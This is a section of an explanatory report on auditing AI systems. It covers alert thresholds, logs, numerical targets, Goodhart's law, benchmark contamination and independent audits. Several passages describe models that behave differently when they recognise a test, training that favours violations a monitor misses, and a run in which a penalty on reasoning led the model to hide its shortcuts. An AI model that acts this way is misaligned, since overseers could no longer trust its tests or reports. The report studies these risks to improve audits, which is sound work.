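Availability needs faster alerts than drift because an outage can exhaust a month's error budget in less than an hour. However, alerting whenever errors exceed the level the target allows can produce many alerts that need no action. According to Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to alerts for service targets, engineers with a 99.9% target and a check every ten minutes could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the target.

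Google recommends alerts that depend on the burn rate, which is the speed at which a service uses its error budget:

burn rate = current error rate ÷ error rate that the target allows.

A 99.9% target allows an error rate of 0.1%. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, or 720 hours. If 1.44% of requests fail, the burn rate is 14.4, and one hour uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2%, of the budget. Google suggests these starting values:

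| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Error rate for a 99.9% target | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | Call an engineer immediately |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | Call an engineer immediately |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | Open a ticket for the next working day |

In a complete outage with steady traffic, the average error rate over the past hour reaches 1.44% after about 52 seconds, so the first alert comes within a minute. Google also requires the burn rate to be above 14.4 over the past five minutes, so the alert stops soon after the service recovers instead of continuing for up to an hour.

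These values do not suit every service. If a service receives ten requests an hour, a single failure produces an error rate of 10% and a burn rate of 100, and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. With a target of 90%, a complete outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, so the first alert can never fire. An auditor should therefore check that each alert is able to fire, ideally by asking to see a test.

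### Why one combined score hides failures

Managers often want a single number for the whole dashboard. Suppose a system scores 99, 98, 97 and 40 on four indicators. Its average is 83.5, which would pass a threshold of 80 even though the system fails badly on one indicator. A system that scores 83.5 on every indicator has the same average, but an auditor would have quite different concerns about it.

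Other formulas reduce the problem without removing it. The geometric mean penalises low values more heavily but is still 78 for these scores. Weights let the provider reduce the influence of its worst result. The scales also may not be comparable, since 99% would be poor for availability (more than seven hours of downtime a month) but extraordinary for accuracy under attack.

The same thing can happen within one indicator. Google suggests that small, related services can share an alert to reduce false alarms, but warns that the complete failure of one of them may then go unnoticed. A dashboard for auditors should have a separate minimum for each claim. If managers need a summary, a count such as "two claims supported, three contradicted, three unproven or out of date" is more informative than an average.

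### What practitioners and NIST say about monitoring

Owotogbe and colleagues asked their 128 practitioners about dashboards and several related requirements. The table shows how many agreed or disagreed that an audit framework should include each one. The rest were neutral.

| Requirement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Documented risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% | 6.3% |
| Logs that help to diagnose failures | 84.4% | 4.7% |
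| Assessment tools with adjustable settings, including thresholds | 83.6% | 5.5% |
| Continuous, automated monitoring | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Dashboards and visualisations | 76.6% | 9.4% |

Most practitioners wanted dashboards, but the requirement ranked near the bottom, with only four of the 43 receiving less agreement. In written comments, one respondent called dashboards optional, and two others stressed that dashboards should not replace a documented and authoritative body of evidence. The latter objection is sound, because the example table can show a membership test's TPR of 3.0% but not how the company separated members from non-members, which an auditor must know before relying on the figure.

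The survey is weak evidence of what experienced auditors need. Owotogbe and colleagues recruited volunteers through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 57% of them were aged 18 to 24. About 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only 29 of the 128 respondents had monitored robustness after deployment.

NIST's report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, and divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The example dashboard mainly covers functionality, operations and security. For instance, it has no row for whether customers notice wrong answers, which is a human factors measure. A company could meet every threshold in the table and still know little about how its assistant affects people.

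Rao and colleagues also found that practitioners lack agreed baselines, thresholds and reliable correct answers to compare with a system's output. Workshop participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) turns NIST's categories into six types of audit and proposes that auditors continuously estimate the risk that a system violates a stated constraint, which would make auditing similar to monitoring. Continuous estimation could work well for availability, where data arrive every second, but it is much harder for privacy, where each estimate needs a new attack. Someone also has to judge whether the constraint and the data are adequate, because monitoring alone cannot establish this.

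### Logs that an auditor can check

The figures on a dashboard are only as reliable as the records they come from. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend logs that cover inputs, outputs, model versions, settings, alerts and failures. The company should keep these logs for a fixed period and protect them from alteration.

A hash chain can make alterations to the logs detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a record, and even a tiny change to the record produces a different code. Each new record includes the hash of the one before it. If the company sends the latest hash to the auditor every day, it cannot later edit or delete an old record without causing a mismatch with the hashes the auditor holds. The chain does not reveal events the company never logged or entries that were false from the start. To find those, the auditor has to compare the logs with an independent source, such as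 the payment processor's list of refunds.

The auditor should also be able to recompute each figure from the raw records. In November, the assistant failed to answer 6,000 of 4.32 million requests, which gives an availability of 99.86%. If the company had left out 1,800 of those failures as "planned maintenance", the dashboard would have shown 99.90% and the claim would have passed. An auditor who had only the final percentage could not have discovered the omission.

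To recompute the valid-answer rate, the auditor has to grade some of the answers again. If the auditor rechecks 100 answers that the reviewers marked as valid and finds that five are not, the estimated rate falls from 93.9% to about 89%, below the acceptance threshold. The Digital Transformation Agency advises Australian government agencies to keep verifying that their metrics correctly reflect errors, failures and successes. For attack tests, the auditor needs the attack code, the settings and the full transcripts, including those of failed attempts.

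Two obstacles came up at NIST's workshops. Logs are often scattered across many components, so an auditor may be unable to follow one request through all of them unless each one records the same request number. Logs also contain customers' private messages. The company can replace names with codes or let the auditor run calculations on site at the company, which protects customers better than handing over a copy. If the auditor still cannot recompute a figure, the audit report should label it as the company's own statement.

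## Numerical targets as proof of compliance

A fixed target is a threshold that a regulator, customer or company sets in advance and uses alone to decide whether a system complies. Such a target has advantages over a general duty to be "appropriate", but it also gives providers a reason to raise the score without improving the system.

### The case for fixed targets

Suppose two auditors agree that a classifier's accuracy is 93%. If the rule requires 95%, both have to reject it. If the rule requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, as Article 15 of the EU AI Act does, one may accept the classifier because competing products do no better, while the other rejects it because of the harm its mistakes cause. A fixed target prevents this disagreement and gives an auditor who wants to keep the client less room to be lenient.

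Regulators can also enforce a numerical target more easily than a general standard. To fine a provider for missing a 95% target, they only have to prove the score. Under a general standard, they would also have to show that the provider's idea of "appropriate" was unreasonable. Providers benefit too, because they know what a system has to achieve before they build it. Customers can compare products that were given the same test.

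Some compliance tools treat the lack of a numerical threshold as a defect in itself. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the travel technology company Amadeus that reads a provider's answers to a questionnaire and lists gaps in compliance with the AI Act. It lists a gap when a provider measures a metric but has no absolute acceptance threshold for it. "Better than baseline" does not count as a threshold, and neither does a threshold that covers only the model. The first exclusion makes sense because a classifier that detects 45% of melanomas beats a baseline of 40% but still misses more than half of them. At least three of the nine AI systems in the evaluation had this type of gap.

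The software found 32 of the 37 gaps that experts had identified and reported eight others. But it assesses a provider's description of its practices, so a provider could close a gap by writing down a threshold of 60%. Driouich and colleagues warn users not to treat the output as certification of compliance.

### Goodhart's law

The main objection to fixed targets is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording in 1997. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) reports that central banks in several countries targeted a monetary measure that had moved with inflation, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down.

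*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four mechanisms behind the law, which Manheim and Garrabrant had classified in 2018. Each can affect an audit:

- Regressional: the score matches the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly luck.
- Extremal: the relationship holds for ordinary systems but not at extreme values. An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless.
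- Causal: raising the score does not affect the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: a person or a model manipulates the score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the score too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between the score and the goal occur. For example, if scores are never off by more than a point or two, the highest-scoring of 1,000 systems is probably still a good one, but if a few systems have memorised the answers and score 30 points too high, the top system is probably one of those.

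A target can also be wrong before anyone tries to manipulate it. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe a US health algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm could have passed an audit of how accurately it predicted costs.

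### Choosing an easy test

A numerical target means little unless the test is also specified. Suppose a contract limits the attack success rate to 5%. On Gray Swan's older benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 would have met that target with one attempt per scenario (4.7%) but missed it with ten (33.6%). The provider of an image classifier can similarly make it look more robust by testing it with a small perturbation limit or a weak attack, and many fragile defences have appeared strong for this reason.

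A numerical target has to specify the score, the test data, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. Even a target this detailed becomes less demanding over time, because the specified attacks stay the same while real attackers improve.

### Training to the test

Developers can train on a test without meaning to. For example, the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public code repositories, which many developers also use as training data. OpenAI, which created this version of the test, stopped reporting scores on it in February and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

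OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task after seeing only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that GPT-5.2 knew about it from the software's release notes.

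The "almost impossible" tasks existed because the test had faults. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. OpenAI selected these tasks for their difficulty, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole test. But the roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of all 500, so a model that solved every task except these would score about 84%. A target of 90% would therefore have rejected an excellent programmer, while a model that had memorized the answers could have passed.

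Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also reports that scores rose significantly after it upgraded the test environments, the token limits and the software around the models in February 2026. An unchanged model that scored just below a fixed target in January could have passed in March.

### Reporting the best of several tests

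If the target is 95% and a classifier's true accuracy is 94%, the classifier will still score 95% or more by chance on about one in five tests of 500 independent items. If the provider runs k such tests on different items and reports only the best, the chance of passing is about 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

| Tests run | Chance that the best score reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

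With five tests, the best score averages about 95.2%. A provider can favour high scores without intending to deceive anyone, because a team that discards a run when "something looked wrong" will usually look harder for faults in low scores than in high ones.

Two rules make this much harder. If the auditor combines all five tests into one with 2,500 items, the classifier's chance of passing falls to about 2%. If the lower end of the confidence interval must reach 95%, even the best of five tests will pass less than 1% of the time. The first rule works only if the auditor knows about every test, so the provider should register each one before running it.

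### Narrowing the definition

A provider can also change what counts as a successful attack. In the comparison of automated judges, counting only the most harmful of five ratings cut one attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Under a 2% limit, that change alone would have turned a fail into a pass.

Excluding test items has a similar effect. Developers have often left out SWE-bench Verified tasks that did not run properly on their computers. GPT-5's score covered 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covered 489, while Epoch AI uses 484. Epoch AI calculates that its own exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and in one comparison they changed it by 0.1. These exclusions were probably harmless, but a difference of 3.2 points can determine whether a system passes. An auditor should ask for a list of excluded items and the reason for each.

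### Changing the system afterwards

A provider may pass a prompt injection test with strict safeguards, then loosen them when customers complain about blocked requests. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but small changes can add up. If each of ten updates lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, a classifier that passed at 96% falls to 93%, although no single update looks important.

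### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent for a system that behaves differently under test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering position and speed. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions outside the laboratory.

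Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary sessions but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of tests, the share in which Mythos 5.2 showed signs of doing so in the Anthropic audit mentioned earlier, its measured rate is 0.57 × 5%, or about 2.9%, which would meet a limit of 3%.

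*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treated manipulation of a measure by the model itself as a future possibility, because the models it studied were not capable enough. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, now offers an explanation of how ordinary training could produce it. The analysis concerns an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Let g be the extra reward from a violation, d the chance of detection and c the penalty. Breaking the rule raises the expected reward whenever

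g > d × c.

If the gain from a violation (g) is 1, the penalty for a detected violation (c) is 5 and the monitor detects 10% of violations, the expected penalty is 0.5, so training favours the violation. At a detection rate of 30%, the expected penalty is 1.5 and training favours obedience, unless the agent learns to evade the monitor. Baum adds that an agent that can distinguish alignment training from training on tasks may learn to follow safety rules only during alignment training.

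A training run at Google shows how a measure can improve while the behaviour gets worse. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

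An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Google analysed only a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to other systems. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result to illustrate why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

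*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but an auditor still has to ask whether the test could have detected concealed cheating.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early example of a legal duty to publish an AI metric. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Violations can lead to civil penalties.

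The law's main metric is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If an employer selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Many people compare the ratio with the "four-fifths rule" from the 1978 US federal guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can still comply with Local Law 144, although it may break other laws against discrimination.

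The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. If an employer selects 12 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women, the ratio is 0.83. If it selects one fewer woman, the ratio falls to 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold. The ratio also depends on how the auditor groups the data.

| Jobs | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 |
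| Office | 30 of 300 (10%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 0.70 |
| All jobs | 130 of 500 (26%) | 119 of 500 (23.8%) | 0.92 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for both kinds of job, but passes it comfortably when the auditor combines them, because more women applied for the jobs that were easier to get. Choices like this matter because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, the city's rules leave many details to the auditor, including what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also allow audits to exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if they disclose the exclusion. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list impact ratios and data reliability among the problems they met. Their company developed software for these audits, so it has a commercial interest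 in the subject.

Coverage turned out to be a bigger problem than the ratio. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The missing audits do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only to tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

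The city's enforcement agency also struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to a summary of the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit on the website 100 Percent Bronx (2025). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit as calling the enforcement "ineffective".

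A minimum impact ratio would not have solved this problem, because an employer that publishes no audit has no ratio to compare with the minimum. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The EU plans to give technical standards a stronger legal effect. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption begins only after the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

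Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show in some other way that its system complies. If the provider does follow it, an authority needs evidence that the system falls short in order to object. This gives the provider much of the predictability of a fixed target, even if the standard sets no passing score and only prescribes how to choose a metric, run the test and justify the threshold.

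The presumption also makes Goodhart's law a more serious problem, because a weakness in a harmonised standard could affect every system that relies on it, not just the customers of one provider with a weak test. The presumption should not cover matters that the standard leaves out. For example, a standard on accuracy and robustness would give no presumption about confidentiality attacks, which Article 15 treats as cybersecurity.

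The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one standard for accuracy and robustness and another for cybersecurity. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules partly because standards were late. Until the Commission lists these two standards, providers cannot rely on the presumption for Article 15's requirements.

### Thresholds as triggers

One remedy is to treat a threshold as a trigger for investigation. If a system misses a 95% target, the provider has to explain why and correct the problem. If it reaches the target, the auditor still checks the test, the system version and the metric's definition before accepting the claim. This removes much of the reward for barely passing, but also much of the predictability that made the target attractive. It also requires more skilled auditors, and a provider can dispute their judgement for months.

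One compromise is to make the threshold necessary but not sufficient. A system that clearly misses it fails, which keeps the rule enforceable, but a system that meets it only moves on to the rest of the audit. This especially suits attack tests, which can show that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

### Tests that the provider has not seen

If the auditor chooses the test and keeps it secret, it is harder for a provider to pick an easy one or train on the answers. NIST's programme of tests on undisclosed data follows this approach. OpenAI also recommends privately written tests, but calls them "resource-intensive" because they need experts to write the tasks and trained reviewers to grade the answers.

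Secrecy has other drawbacks. The provider cannot easily check for faulty questions, and the faults in SWE-bench Verified came to light partly because outsiders could examine it. A secret test also becomes less secret each time an auditor sends it to a provider's servers. Suppose an auditor has 5,000 questions and draws 500 at random for each audit. After five audits, the provider has seen about 41% of the questions. A system that is 90% accurate on new questions, but always right on those it has seen, would then score about 94% on the sixth audit.

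The auditor therefore has to keep adding questions, and should publish old ones so that others can check their quality. Secret questions do not help if a system can detect whenever it is being tested. In that case, auditors need to measure the system in ordinary use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars.

### Expiry dates and retesting

An expiry date limits how long a provider can rely on an old result. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retests. If an update makes a system unsafe at a random point in the quarter, the next test will come about six and a half weeks later on average, unless the update triggers one.

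Frequent testing takes more work. An adaptive attack that takes an outside team three weeks would take twelve weeks a year if repeated four times. Frequent testing also makes a good system more likely to fail at least once by chance. A classifier with a true accuracy of 96% scores below 95% on about 11% of tests with 500 items, so over four tests the chance of at least one such failure is about 37%. A provider that may repeat a failed test can report its best result, so the auditor should combine the results of the first and second tests.

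### Written assurance arguments

An assurance argument explains in writing why the evidence supports the claim. For the photo filter on the example dashboard, the provider would have to defend each of these steps:

1. The attackers who matter can change each colour value by at most 4/255 without spoiling the picture for viewers.
2. The 1,000 test photos represent what customers upload.
3. The proofs show that the filter withstands every such change on 41% of those photos.
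4. A filter that withstands them on 35% of photos is good enough, because staff review the reported pictures that get through.
5. The tested version is the one in use.

The dashboard's acceptance threshold covers only the third step. If the provider writes out the other steps, the auditor can challenge them, for example by asking whether staff really review the reported pictures. The provider should also list the evidence against its claim and the findings that would make it withdraw the claim.

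Such arguments take time to write, need an expert reader, and can become a formality. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, criticised its safety case as essentially a paperwork exercise by people who already assumed the aircraft was safe. A weak argument in a long document can be harder to notice than a single bad number, so an auditor should look first for the step with the least evidence.

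### Independent auditors

All these remedies rely more on the auditor's judgement than a fixed target does, so the auditor needs to be more independent. Diakopoulos writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that conflicts of interest can compromise an audit's findings, and that strong audits are clear about their scope, thresholds and data limitations. Desai points out that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or the qualifications an assessor needs. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs an assurance firm that would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

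The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, that shows one way to reduce that risk. Factories there had to meet numerical pollution limits, and normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors falsely reported compliance much less often, and their factories reduced pollution.

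AI auditors need more specialised skills than people who measure chimney smoke, and there may be too few of them for random assignment to work. Someone also has to pay into the fund. Desai warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller developers and suggests matching the requirements to the risk. A regulator could demand a full independent attack test for an agent that can move customers' money, but accept the provider's own measurements for a tool that suggests tags for holiday photos.
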